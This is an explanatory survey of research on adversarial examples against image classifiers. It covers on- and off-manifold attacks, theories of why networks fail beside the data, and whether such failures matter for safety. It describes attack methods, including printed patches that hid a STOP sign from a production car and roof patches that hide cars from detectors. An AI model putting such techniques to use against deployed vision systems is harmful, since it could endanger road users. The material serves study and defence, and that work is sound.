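Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones, but for standard networks this is true only on CIFAR-10, by two percentage points. The results show more clearly that training against one kind of attack gives little protection against the other. For example, a network that resists changes to individual pixels can still fail when the whole image changes in a plausible way.

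The latent attacks may be strong partly because they make large changes to the pixels. Xiao and colleagues set the limit in latent space according to the quality of the generated images, and they acknowledge that the results can be far from the originals in pixel space. To compare attacks of equal size, they also approximated the manifold by the directions in which the training images of a class vary most. An attack that could change CIFAR-10 photographs only along the top 500 of these directions reduced accuracy to 12%. An attack restricted to the 500 directions of least variation reduced it to 22%, and an unrestricted attack reduced it to 5.27%.

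The experiment fairly compares two kinds of change, but it isn't clear that one kind stays on the manifold and the other leaves it. If the manifold has 20 dimensions, at least 480 of the first 500 directions leave it. The directions are also the same for every image in a class, so they can't follow the manifold's curvature. The first 500 mostly describe broad patches of light and color, while the last 500 describe fine grain. So the experiment shows that standard networks are at least as vulnerable to smooth patterns as to fine ones.

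Xiao and colleagues report accuracies of 58.74% and 66.43% for an adversarially trained network and 1,000 directions. They give the lower accuracy for the directions of least variation, which contradicts their conclusion that on-manifold attacks are stronger, so they probably swapped the two figures.

They also offer a theory of why adversarial training neglects the manifold. In their model, the images of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, and the loss is the negative log probability density of an image. If the data don't vary at all in some direction, a small step that way makes the image infinitely improbable, so the loss is infinite and the attack always goes there. Adversarial training then changes the network's estimate of the variance λ in each direction by a factor of

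1/2 + 1/(Lλ) + √(1/(Lλ) + 1/4),

where L is larger for weaker attacks. With Lλ = 100 the factor is 1.02, and with Lλ = 0.1 it is about 14. Training therefore adapts the network mainly to directions in which natural images hardly vary. The eigenvalues that Xiao and colleagues measured on MNIST and CIFAR-10 showed the same tendency. However, the loss in this model grows whenever an image becomes less probable, whether or not its class changes. An attack that maximizes it has to leave the manifold, so we can't take the theory as an independent explanation of why classifiers give wrong answers there.

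### The decoder and the label

The results for the curves and the photographs may disagree because the networks learned the photograph manifolds less well. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ImageNet about 1.2 million, whereas Kindermans and Staats had far more data for a simpler problem. Stutz and colleagues' argument implies that a network with an 8% test error should have many on-manifold errors.

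But it may also come from the decoder. A learned decoder can produce images that no camera would, with smudges or odd textures, and a latent attack can find these. Such an example counts as on-manifold only because the manifold is defined incorrectly. Results from latent-adversarial training suggest that this matters. The training greatly improved test accuracy on FONTS, where the decoder is exact, but helped less on EMNIST and not at all on Fashion-MNIST. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, the same kind of training raised ImageNet accuracy by more than three points but lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by almost 13. Training on the generated CIFAR-10 images probably would not have lowered accuracy so much if the images had been realistic.

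A decoder can also err by leaving out natural images. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) says that attacks confined to a generator's output can fail because the output has few dimensions and doesn't reproduce the original photograph exactly. It proposes adding the difference between two generated images to the photograph, which doubles the number of available dimensions. The search then starts from the real photograph, but the result is no longer guaranteed to be on the manifold.

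Errors about the true label make on-manifold attacks look stronger than they are. Both studies of photographs try to prevent this by using a separate generator for each class. Kindermans and Staats point out that this assumes the classes don't overlap, and that even in MNIST a 1 and a 7 can be indistinguishable. A generator for sevens can then produce an image that most people would call a 1, and the network's answer of "1" would count as a failure.

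### Tests with diffusion models

Diffusion models produce much more realistic images than the generators of 2018 and 2022, so they should approximate the manifold better. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) uses one to look for "natural adversarial samples", which it defines as unaltered natural images that a network misclassifies.

The obvious method is to guide the model while it turns static into a picture. At each step, the usual direction for a prompt such as "burger" gets an extra push:

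direction = denoising direction for the prompt + s × slope of log p(wrong class | x).

Collins and colleagues report that this tends to produce ordinary adversarial examples. The pictures made with and without the push differ only by a small perturbation. They suggest that the diffusion model pulls the picture toward the manifold while the classifier pulls it toward the nearest region with the wrong label, and that the picture ends up in a region of errors right next to the manifold. Using a realistic generator therefore doesn't guarantee that the examples lie on the manifold.

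Their own method also directs the model toward pictures that combine both classes, with prompts such as "banana and burger". It computes the push from several transformed copies of the picture, because small perturbations usually stop working once the picture is cropped or rotated. They then tested whether pictures made to fool a ResNet-50 also fooled other networks. The table gives the share of pictures that each network misclassified.

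| Images | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 5.3% | 7.6% | 10.9% |
| Pixel attack | 99.4% | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| Simple guidance toward a random class | 99.6% | 35.0% | 25.8% |
| Simple guidance toward a similar class | 99.9% | 42.5% | 29.7% |
| NatADiff, similar class | 99.3% | 68.3% | 45.3% |

The pixel attack had almost no effect on the other two networks. We would expect this if different networks have similar boundaries on the manifold, where their training data lies, but unrelated boundaries off it. The NatADiff pictures fooled the other networks much more often, as do natural images that one network misclassifies.

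The last row is less impressive for two reasons. First, simple guidance toward a random class mostly adds a small perturbation, and small perturbations barely transfer, yet it still yields error rates of about 26% to 35% on every other network tested. This is probably because networks misclassify many generated pictures even without an attack, and the NatADiff figures would include the same errors. Second, the intended label may again be wrong. A picture made partly from the prompt "banana and burger" may show a banana, and a network that answers "banana" would not be making much of a mistake.

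Collins and colleagues also measured how closely their pictures resembled ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that networks get wrong. Lower scores mean greater similarity. For the ResNet-50, their method scored 77.3 with random target classes, against 92.4 for simple guidance. With similar target classes, which transferred better, it scored 95.9 against 92.7, so those pictures were no closer to ImageNet-A than the ones from simple guidance.

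Other recent work uses diffusion models but tests the question less directly. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes a search over the noise fed into a denoiser, which finds denoised images that look unchanged but mislead a classifier. However, the denoising takes a single step, and Collins and colleagues note that one-step results are typically of lower quality than those of the full process, so they may not be on the manifold. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches the compressed image format inside a diffusion model. This is a weak restriction, since in Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, the format has 16,384 numbers per image and can also encode images that are not natural.

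Papers in this literature also use the word "manifold" inconsistently. *DPAC* (2025) splits the push from the classifier into a part that keeps the image's probability density constant and a part that changes it, and treats only the second as leaving the manifold. By that definition, only one direction at each point leads off the manifold, whereas more than 3,000 do for a 20-dimensional manifold in the sense of Stutz and colleagues. In *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) assume that pixel attacks drift off the manifold and therefore transfer poorly. Their correction improves transfer, but it can be as simple as resizing the image. Resizing removes fine detail, so the improvement may only show that smoother changes transfer better.

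*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) applies the latent attack to a driving system that draws a road map from camera images. The search keeps the road layout fixed and varies features such as shadows and road texture until the map gets worse. Because the layout is fixed, the correct map doesn't change, which largely solves the label problem.

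### Counting directions without a generator

A network's behavior near photographs can also be measured without modeling the manifold. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, took 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the shortest change to each that altered the network's answer. They then repeated the search, each time looking for the shortest such change at right angles to all the previous ones, for up to 50 directions. The distance to the decision boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next. For a standard network, the changes became noticeable only after the 50th direction, and for an adversarially trained one at about the 20th.

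A d-dimensional manifold has at most d directions at right angles to each other. If we take 50 perpendicular directions and add up the share of each one's squared length that lies along the manifold, the total can't exceed d. With d = 20, the average share is at most 20/50 = 40%, so on average at least 60% of the squared length of these changes points off the manifold. With d = 26, the highest of Pope and colleagues' estimates for CIFAR-10, it is at least 48%. This agrees with the projections on FONTS and EMNIST without relying on the quality of a decoder. However, the estimate of d may be far too low, and if d were 200, all 50 directions could lie along the manifold.

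## Why would networks fail just beside the data manifold?

The usual explanation is that training images lie on or near the data manifold, so training corrects the network's errors there but barely constrains its outputs elsewhere in pixel space. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argue in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that the manifold's high codimension (about 3,000 for 32 × 32 color images) is a key source of adversarial examples. A network can classify the whole manifold correctly and still misclassify many points right beside it.

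### How much of the surrounding space the training images cover

If an attacker may move any natural image by up to r, a robust network has to be right throughout the tube of radius r around the manifold. Adversarial training covers only a ball of radius r around each training image. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared the volume of these balls with the volume of the tube. If r is small enough that the tube doesn't run into itself, then

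share of the tube covered ≤ |X| × π^(d/2) × [ Γ((D − d)/2 + 1) / Γ(D/2 + 1) ] × r^d / Vol_d(M),

where |X| is the number of training images and Vol_d(M) is the manifold's own d-dimensional volume. For a fixed training set, this share goes to zero as the codimension grows.

Adding training images until the balls cover the whole manifold can still leave almost all of the tube uncovered. Suppose the manifold is flat and the training images form a grid just dense enough for the balls to cover it. With d = 20 and D = 3,072, the balls cover at most about 10^−20 of the tube, because nearly all of the tube's volume is near its outer surface. Half of the volume is more than 0.9997r from the manifold, and a ball of radius r reaches that far out only above points of the manifold within about 0.02r of its center.

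The theorem shows where training allows the network to be wrong, not where it is wrong. In Kindermans and Staats's curve experiment, training on noise stabilized the network even at distances where noisy images almost never occurred. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training image, is right throughout the tube if the training images are dense enough on the manifold, even without off-manifold examples. In one setting, a method guaranteed to be right only inside the balls needs at least 2^(d/2) times as many training images, or about 1,000 times as many for d = 20.

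In experiments on two concentric circles in spaces with more and more extra dimensions, ordinary networks became steadily easier to attack, while a nearest-neighbor classifier resisted the same adversarial examples. So extra dimensions make errors possible, but whether they occur depends on how the classifier learns.

### Weights that training doesn't change

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, worked out what gradient descent does in a simple case. The data lie in a flat d-dimensional subspace P through the origin, and each example has the label y = 1 or y = −1. The network has m hidden units and computes

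N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ × max(0, wᵢ·x).

The network's prediction is the sign of N(x). The weights wᵢ start at random values with variance 1/D in each coordinate. Each uᵢ is 1/√m or −1/√m, and only the wᵢ change during training.

For a training example (x, y), the slope of the loss L with respect to wᵢ is

L′(yN(x)) × y × uᵢ × x

if unit i is active, and zero otherwise. Everything in front of x is a single number, so each update to wᵢ is a multiple of a training example and lies in P. Let ŵᵢ be the part of wᵢ at right angles to P. Training never changes it, so after a million steps it still has its random starting value.

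This doesn't matter on the data, because ŵᵢ·x = 0 for every x in P. But a step z off the subspace changes the input of unit i by ŵᵢ·z. At a point with k active units, the slope of N in the off-subspace directions is the sum of uᵢŵᵢ over those units. Each of its D − d coordinates adds up k independent random terms with variance 1/(mD), which gives

squared off-subspace slope ≈ (k/m) × (D − d)/D.

Melamed and colleagues prove that the squared slope is at least half this value, except with probability e^(−(D − d)/16). The slope is about 0.7 when half the units are active, D = 3,072 and d = 20.

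They also show that one fixed off-subspace direction can flip the answer at any point of P. The required length is at most

8√2 × |N(x)| × (m/k′) × √(D/(D − d)),

where k′ is the number of active units whose uᵢ has the opposite sign to N(x). This length hardly depends on D, while the length of a typical image grows with √D, so for large enough images the change is relatively tiny.

At realistic sizes, the guarantee is too weak to be useful. A confidence of 99% corresponds to N(x) = 4.6, and with a quarter of the units counted in k′, the formula gives a length of about 208, while opposite corners of the box for 32 × 32 color images are only 55 apart. The proof also requires D − d to be at least 32(m − 1) × log(m²D), which here limits the network to eight hidden units. The slope gives a more realistic estimate of 4.6/0.7 ≈ 6.5, but this is still about 30 gray levels per pixel value, an easily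 visible change. Deeper networks can have steeper slopes, but the proof doesn't cover them.

The experiments are better evidence for the mechanism. If leftover starting weights cause the weakness, smaller starting weights should make a network more robust off the subspace but not along it. Melamed and colleagues found this pattern in a three-layer network trained on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. In theory, L2 regularization should also help, because it shrinks every weight slightly at each step and training on the data doesn't restore ŵᵢ.

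### Clusters that don't share a subspace

*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) objects that this weakness disappears if training continues until it converges. The trained parts of the weights keep growing while ŵᵢ stays the same, so its relative influence shrinks toward zero. In the limit, each weight vector is a weighted sum of training examples, so it has no component outside their subspace.

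Another proposed cause is a small random shift in the position of each cluster of data. In this model, the data form K clusters, each on its own d-dimensional flat piece, and a shift with variance τ² per coordinate displaces each piece slightly in all D dimensions. Because the shifts differ between clusters, they help to tell the classes apart, and a converged network relies on them. An attacker can then change the network's answer by adding a combination of these shifts to an input.

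For a two-layer network trained to convergence, Haldar and colleagues prove that new samples get the right label with high probability, but that an off-manifold change of order

d / ( c × √(K(D − d)τ²) )

is enough to flip it, where c is the smaller class's share of the clusters. The quantity (D − d)τ² is roughly the squared length of the off-manifold shift. Extra dimensions therefore make the network weaker only while they make the shift longer. The assumptions keep τ² at or below the order of d/D, so the bound on the length levels off as D grows. The largest change to any one pixel does go to zero, since the same total length is spread over more pixels.

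The theorem also gives an on-manifold change that flips the answer and is about as long as the off-manifold change, or slightly shorter. By this result, networks aren't especially weak off the manifold when we measure straight-line distance. The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. The cluster centers must be nearly perpendicular to one another, and there must be fewer than about d/10 clusters, so at most two for d = 20.

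In one experiment, Haldar and colleagues added gray borders to MNIST digits. Wider borders let shorter attacks succeed, until the effect leveled off. The border is identical in every image, so it contains no shift that could separate the classes. Weights left over from initialization may therefore explain this result better than their theory does.

They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches at three resolutions. The estimated intrinsic dimension stayed between 21 and 23, while the networks became more vulnerable as the resolution rose from 64 × 64 to 320 × 320 pixels. But the attack could change each pixel value by the same amount at every resolution, so its total length was up to five times as great at the highest resolution as at the lowest. We would expect that alone to make the networks somewhat less robust.

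### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) argue in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* that a network learns a boundary that lies almost flat along the data. If the data are pictured as a flat horizontal sheet with patches of red and blue points, the boundary dips just below the red patches and rises just above the blue ones, rather than separating the colors with vertical walls, which would be the obvious way.

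According to their model, training first pulls the boundary close to the sheet, usually within a few epochs (passes through the training data), and then slowly forms the dimples. The network's output changes steeply in the vertical direction, so shallow dimples are enough to put every training point on the correct side. An adversarial example is a short vertical step through the boundary. This would explain why adversarial changes look like noise, since the step is roughly perpendicular to the direction of real images of the other class and doesn't need to resemble them.

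We can see both phases directly in toy problems with two or three input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues tracked the average distance from test images to the decision boundary of a ResNet-50. The distance fell quickly in the first epochs and then fluctuated. This fits the two-phase model, but a boundary can come close to the test images without following the manifold between them.

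Their main experiment compared attacks along the manifold with attacks off it. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, an encoder and decoder trained together to rebuild images, and found the on-manifold directions by slightly changing each latent variable. They ran projected gradient descent without restrictions, only in the on-manifold directions, and only at right angles to them. The table gives the average length of a successful change as a percentage of the unrestricted attack's. The "expected" columns show the result if the network were equally sensitive in all directions, which would be √(D/d) for on-manifold attacks and √(D/(D − d)) for off-manifold ones.

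| Dataset | d used | D | On-manifold, measured | On-manifold, expected | Off-manifold, measured | Off-manifold, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 784 | 364% | 700% | 103% | 101% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 3,072 | 623% | 490% | 101% | 102% |
| ImageNet | 3,584 | 150,528 | 570% | 648% | 102% | 101% |

On-manifold attacks had to go about four to six times as far. This is weaker support for the model than it looks, because the distance was greater than the number of directions predicts only on CIFAR-10. On MNIST it was about half the predicted distance, so that network was more sensitive along the approximate manifold than in a typical direction.

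The approximation is also coarse. For CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues report an average distance of 7.88 between a photograph and its rebuilt version, about 26 times the length of a typical adversarial change. (The mean squared error they report implies a distance of only about 0.55, but even that is longer than the change.)

Volume behaves differently in high dimensions than the picture of a sheet in a room suggests. Suppose the boundary near a photograph is flat and 0.3 away, about the length of the unrestricted attack on CIFAR-10. In three dimensions, 28% of a ball of radius 1 around the photograph would lie beyond the boundary, and a few random samples would find the failure. In 3,072 dimensions, less than 10^−64 of the ball lies beyond it. A random step of length 1 typically changes the distance to the boundary by only about 0.02, because most of the step is in other directions. The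 dimpled-manifold model therefore predicts failures very close to every image, but a violation rate near the image too low for any sampling to distinguish from zero.

### Faint features

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to faint patterns in images that predict the class but that people don't notice, rather than to neglected directions. Networks learn these patterns because they improve accuracy, and an attacker can overwrite them without changing anything a person would see.

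Their best-known experiment is a test of this idea. Shamir and colleagues describe a two-class version with pictures of cats and guacamole:

1. Train a network on correctly labeled pictures.
2. Change each picture slightly so that this network puts it in the other class.
3. Train a new network on only the changed pictures, with the labels the first network now gives them.

Every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person, yet the new network classified unaltered test pictures with good accuracy. It could only have learned to do this from the small changes, so those changes must contain something that also predicts the class in ordinary pictures.

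Shamir and colleagues explain the same result geometrically. The changed pictures all lie just across the first network's boundary, and a second network that fits them ends up with a similar boundary. They regard the two accounts as compatible and suggest that the faint features correspond to off-manifold directions. That correspondence can't be exact, because a pattern that predicts the class of natural images has to vary among them. Both accounts could still be nearly true, as in the model by Haldar and colleagues, where the shift between clusters leads off each cluster's flat piece but is also a real difference between the classes.

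If a network relies on a faint pattern, the distance to failure depends on how much of the pattern an attacker has to add. Random noise contains very little of any particular pattern, so the failures would again be close but rare. This account doesn't predict how the network classifies static, so it doesn't predict the violation rate over the full pixel range either.

### Superposition

A more recent explanation locates the weakness in how networks store information. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions it uses for them can't all be perpendicular. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the network's reading of feature j as

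aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ × (vⱼ·vᵢ),

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction. The sum is interference from other features. It usually stays small on natural inputs, where few features are active at once.

An attacker can make the interference add up. Suppose 100 other features each have an overlap vⱼ·vᵢ of 0.1 with feature j. Raising each of them by 0.05 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the reading of feature j. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel and typically shift the reading by only about 0.05. So this account also predicts that a deliberate change can succeed where random noise of the same size fails.

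*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) first presents evidence from small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. When the features were active less often, the networks used more superposition and became more vulnerable, except that vulnerability temporarily dropped when the networks stored features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability.

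Gorton and Lewis could test only how robustness affects superposition in ResNet-18, not the reverse. They compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones by fitting sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features. The autoencoders fit the more robust networks better, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. But adversarial training might make a network discard fine detail, which could reduce both superposition and vulnerability without one causing the other. They acknowledge that they cannot measure how much superposition contributes to vulnerability in real networks.

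Stevinson and colleagues trained small linear networks and found that attacks closely matched the direction their theory predicted, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). This mostly shows that the attack works well, because the best direction in a linear network follows from the weights whether or not features overlap. Their result on transfer is more informative. As the arrangement of features became more similar across networks, the share of attacks that also fooled another network rose from 5% to 98%. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

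### Rare errors that are close to almost everything

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) reports errors that don't require any of these explanations. The data are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network classifies each point by which sphere it is on. Each sphere's surface has 499 dimensions, so its codimension is only 1.

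They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million new ones, where it made no errors. They then searched for errors along the spheres, so every point they tried was a possible data point with a known label. On the inner sphere, the average distance to an error they could find was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. On-manifold errors like these are why *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* rejects the codimension account as a complete explanation.

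In 500 dimensions, it is normal for errors to be this rare and still this close to everything. The squared coordinates of a point on the unit sphere add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√500 ≈ 0.045 in size. If we call any point the north pole, nearly all of the sphere lies within about 0.13 of the equator. The polar cap that starts at a height of 0.18 contains only about three points in 100,000, but its edge is close to almost all the points on the sphere. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, a cap with the same share of the surface would be a tiny spot around the pole, about 1.3 away from an average point.

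Gilmer and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Of all error sets with a given share of the sphere, a cap is the one farthest from the other points on average. Any network with accuracy p on the inner sphere therefore satisfies, up to a constant factor,

average distance to the nearest error ≤ Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives a limit of about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to 10^−20 raises the limit only to about 0.41. The limit also works in one direction only, because errors can be much closer than a cap would be, however rare they are.

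The error rate in this theorem is the share of the data, and not of an input box. Shafahi and colleagues proved a version for the box, which Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) restate in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. Suppose a classifier assigns less than half of the box to a class, and let U be the highest density of that class's images relative to uniform. Then a random image of the class is either misclassified or within r of a different answer, with a probability of at least

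1 − U × e^(−πr²) / (2πr).

For uniform static, U = 1. With r = 1, the probability is at least 99.3% in any number of dimensions. A similar inequality applies to violations. If they fill a millionth of the box, at least half of all static images are within a distance of about 1.9 from a violation. So the violation rate puts an upper limit on the distance from a typical static image to a violation.

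For 64 × 64 grayscale photographs, the density estimates by Guth and colleagues imply that U is at least about 10^4,670. The bound then gives no information until r reaches about 58, and the opposite corners of the box are only 64 apart, so it doesn't explain failures close to the data. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues likewise found that real image classes become more concentrated as resolution increases, contrary to what such theorems assume. They also cite a proof by Pal and colleagues that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a very small volume. This concentration is therefore necessary for robustness, though it may also be a source of weakness.

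In their experiments, attacks still became easier as resolution increased, for many kinds of network. Their formulas measure the size of a change by its mean squared error, which falls when the same total length is spread over more pixels. The experiments don't establish how much of the trend comes from geometry, the data or the networks.

Gilmer and colleagues used MNIST to show that error rates and distances to errors can be only loosely connected in real data. They considered two hypothetical error sets, each covering everything on one side of a flat boundary. The first boundary cut across a direction in which the digits vary a lot. It made 1% of the digits errors, and the average distance to an error was 6.59. The second cut across a direction in which the digits hardly vary. It made only 0.01% of them errors, but the average distance was 0.084. A network they trained had an error rate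 of 0.7% and an average distance of 1.3.

When volume is measured uniformly, the violation rate can be unrelated to how close the data is to a failure. The corner pixel of an MNIST image always has a value of 0. If a network fails only when this pixel is above 0.99, its violation rate over the full box is 1%, and every digit is 0.99 away from a failure. If it fails only when the pixel is between 0.01 and 0.02, it has the same violation rate, but every digit is just 0.01 away from a failure.

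## Do off-manifold failures matter for safety?

A network can fail on inputs very close to every photograph without harming anyone, as long as nothing moves its inputs off the data manifold. Some researchers conclude that work should focus on the errors networks make on natural images. Others reply that attackers, damaged cameras and unfamiliar places produce off-manifold inputs. Still others accept this but expect the system to detect or repair such inputs before the network classifies them.

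### The case for working on natural errors

If a mistake at x costs c(x), the expected cost per input is

expected cost = ∫_V c(x) × p(x) dx,

where V is the violating set and p is the density of the inputs in use. Where p is zero, even a disastrous mistake adds nothing. Cordeiro and colleagues reason this way when they argue that specifications should cover only on-manifold inputs.

Protecting a network against unusual inputs can also make it less accurate on ordinary ones. In the experiments by Xiao and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the network will misclassify an ordinary image. A defense that raises the test error makes this attack more likely to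 succeed.

Suppose a share q of all inputs comes from an attacker. Adversarial training then reduces the total number of mistakes only if

q × (accuracy gained under attack) > (1 − q) × (accuracy lost without one).

On CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues' network gained 44.79 points of accuracy under the pixel attack but lost 11.08 points without it, so it would improve overall accuracy only if attackers supplied more than 19.8% of the inputs. On ImageNet, training raised accuracy by 38.88 points under attack and lowered it by 1.41 points without one, so the threshold is only 3.5%. Gilmer and colleagues cite a similar comparison in which one defense was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, and another was never the best choice.

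Few cameras face an attacker in one image out of five, which is the CIFAR-10 threshold if all mistakes are equally harmful. But attackers aim for the more harmful mistakes. If a mistake under attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to 0.25%. More fundamentally, whether these inputs occur depends on the input distribution p, and an attacker can change p by submitting them.

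### A proof that averages over the wrong inputs

Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, present a theorem that treats off-manifold risk as negligible. They study long-tailed data, in which a few classes have many training images and the rest have few. Their method trains on adversarial examples but penalizes those that stray from the manifold of the correct class. This manifold consists of internal features, which are the numbers the network computes just before it scores the classes. A small generative model approximates the manifold for each class.

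The theorem concerns the robust risk,

R_robust = average over natural (x, y) of [ max Loss(f(x′), y) over all x′ within ε of x ].

Let x* be the worst x′ for a given image. Xian and colleagues split the robust risk into R_on, from images whose x* stays near the manifold, and R_off, from images whose x* is far from it. They argue that regions far from the manifold have almost no probability under the data distribution, and therefore

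R_off ≤ ρ × (largest possible loss)

for a very small ρ.

This step fails when an attacker chooses the input. The average is over natural images x, but the attacker picks x*. So ρ has to be the share of natural images whose x* is off the manifold, which can be 100% even if every natural image is on it. Suppose all the data lie on a line, and a network is right everywhere on the line and wrong everywhere just above it. The region above the line has zero probability, but every image's worst neighbor is there, so R_off is as large as it can be. The pixel attacks on Kindermans and Staats's curves also worked mostly by leaving the manifold.

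The method's distance measure makes this worse. An attack that makes a network call a cat a dog usually has to move the cat's features toward those of dogs, and so away from the manifold for cats. R_off may therefore contain most successful attacks.

There is also a mismatch between the proof and the method. In training, Xian and colleagues subtract the distance penalty from the loss, but in the proof they add it. With the subtraction, we can only conclude that

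R_robust ≤ R_train + λ × average of d(x*),

where R_train is the training objective, λ is the weight of the penalty and d(x*) measures how far the worst example is from the manifold. This gap can grow with λ, whereas in the theorem it shrinks in proportion to 1/λ.

The experiments are more convincing than the theorem. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that are not restricted to the manifold. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, the new method had 55.10% accuracy under attack, compared with 45.20% for ordinary adversarial training. The attack still lowered the new method's accuracy by about 31 points, from 86.20%.

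Without an attacker, the step would be sound. If every input came from the data distribution, off-manifold inputs would occur with probability ρ and would add at most ρ times the largest loss to the expected loss.

### Which attackers are realistic?

Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by the inputs they can submit. For each kind of attacker, they look for a real system that someone would want to attack.

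| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image with a change that nobody can notice | No compelling example found |
| A given image with any change that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that gets someone past face recognition while guards watch |
| Anything with the required content | A picture that carries a spam advertisement |
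| Anything at all | An input that unlocks a stolen phone |

Most research on defenses assumes something close to the first row. A common motivation is an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars ignore it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could more easily knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, and that cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, since wind also blows them over.

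This is a good argument against concentrating on tiny changes, but it doesn't support ignoring off-manifold inputs. The attackers in the other rows can make larger changes and don't have to stay near the training data. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best available defense for MNIST, which was designed to resist changes of up to 0.3 in each pixel. When they altered only the background around each digit, without that limit, its accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew lines across the digits at random angles, which requires no knowledge of the network and might happen by accident if a lens were scratched. The median number of attempts before an error was six, so for a typical digit roughly one line in nine caused an error.

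### Printed patches on road signs

The stop-sign attack also works on some production cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from popular brands, model years 2023 and 2024. In an empty rooftop parking lot, they stuck printed patches on STOP and 25 mph signs and drove past at up to 5 mph. They had no access to the cars' software, so they computed the patches on two public object detectors, using their own reproductions of three published attacks. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver.

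Without patches, the cars displayed the signs in every run. The researchers then tried 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car, three times each. Two combinations hid the STOP sign from one of the cars in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar networks in the original papers.

Three runs are too few to estimate an attack's success rate precisely. An attack that works 37% of the time would succeed in all three runs one time in 20, and an attack that works 63% of the time would fail in all three equally often. The tests also recorded only what the car displayed, not whether anyone failed to stop.

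Wang and colleagues suggest that memory protects many cars from attacks that hide signs. Three of the four car models kept a sign in memory after detecting it for one second, even when someone then hid it for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, a patch has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. A patch with a 90% chance of working at each of ten independent moments would hide the sign only 35% of the time. A fake sign has to be detected only once, so a 10% chance at each of ten independent moments would give it a 65% chance of success.

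However, memory can't fully explain the results, because the only model without memory resisted every patch, and the model that missed the STOP sign had memory.

Researchers disagree about whether such patches are off-manifold. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, printed patches for car roofs that hide the cars from an overhead camera. A detector not trained on images from the site had an average confidence of 0.83 for cars without a patch and 0.01 for cars with one. They argue that these patches resemble on-manifold attacks, partly because their effects on the detector's internal features closely followed directions in which the data already varied. But they first reduced the features to 30 dimensions, which may have removed many of the directions that lead off the manifold.

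The disagreement also depends on which images define the manifold. A car with a printed pattern on its roof is unlike the training images, but once such cars are on the road, cameras photograph them in normal use, so these photographs are natural images. A manifold estimated from past images may therefore leave out natural images that cameras take later.

This kind of change can also happen without an attacker. Simulated weather, such as snow, rain and fog, lowered the same detector's confidence for cars without patches from 0.83 to 0.63. *ARMOR* trains the detector on images with blacked-out backgrounds and random patches on the cars, which raised confidence under the printed patch to 0.75. However, in a test with moving toy cars and no patches, the detector trained this way reached only 0.65, while one with ordinary fine-tuning reached 0.95. Training for one kind of unusual input can therefore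 make a system worse on another.

### Can a system detect or repair its inputs?

A system that could recognize off-manifold inputs could refuse to act on them. Whether this works depends on whether the attacker or the defender has to commit to a method first. Gilmer and colleagues explain that an attacker with a fixed method produces a fixed distribution of inputs, so a defender can collect samples and train a detector on them. An attacker who already knows the detector can search for an input that both fools the network and gets past the detector. Such attacks have defeated many detectors.

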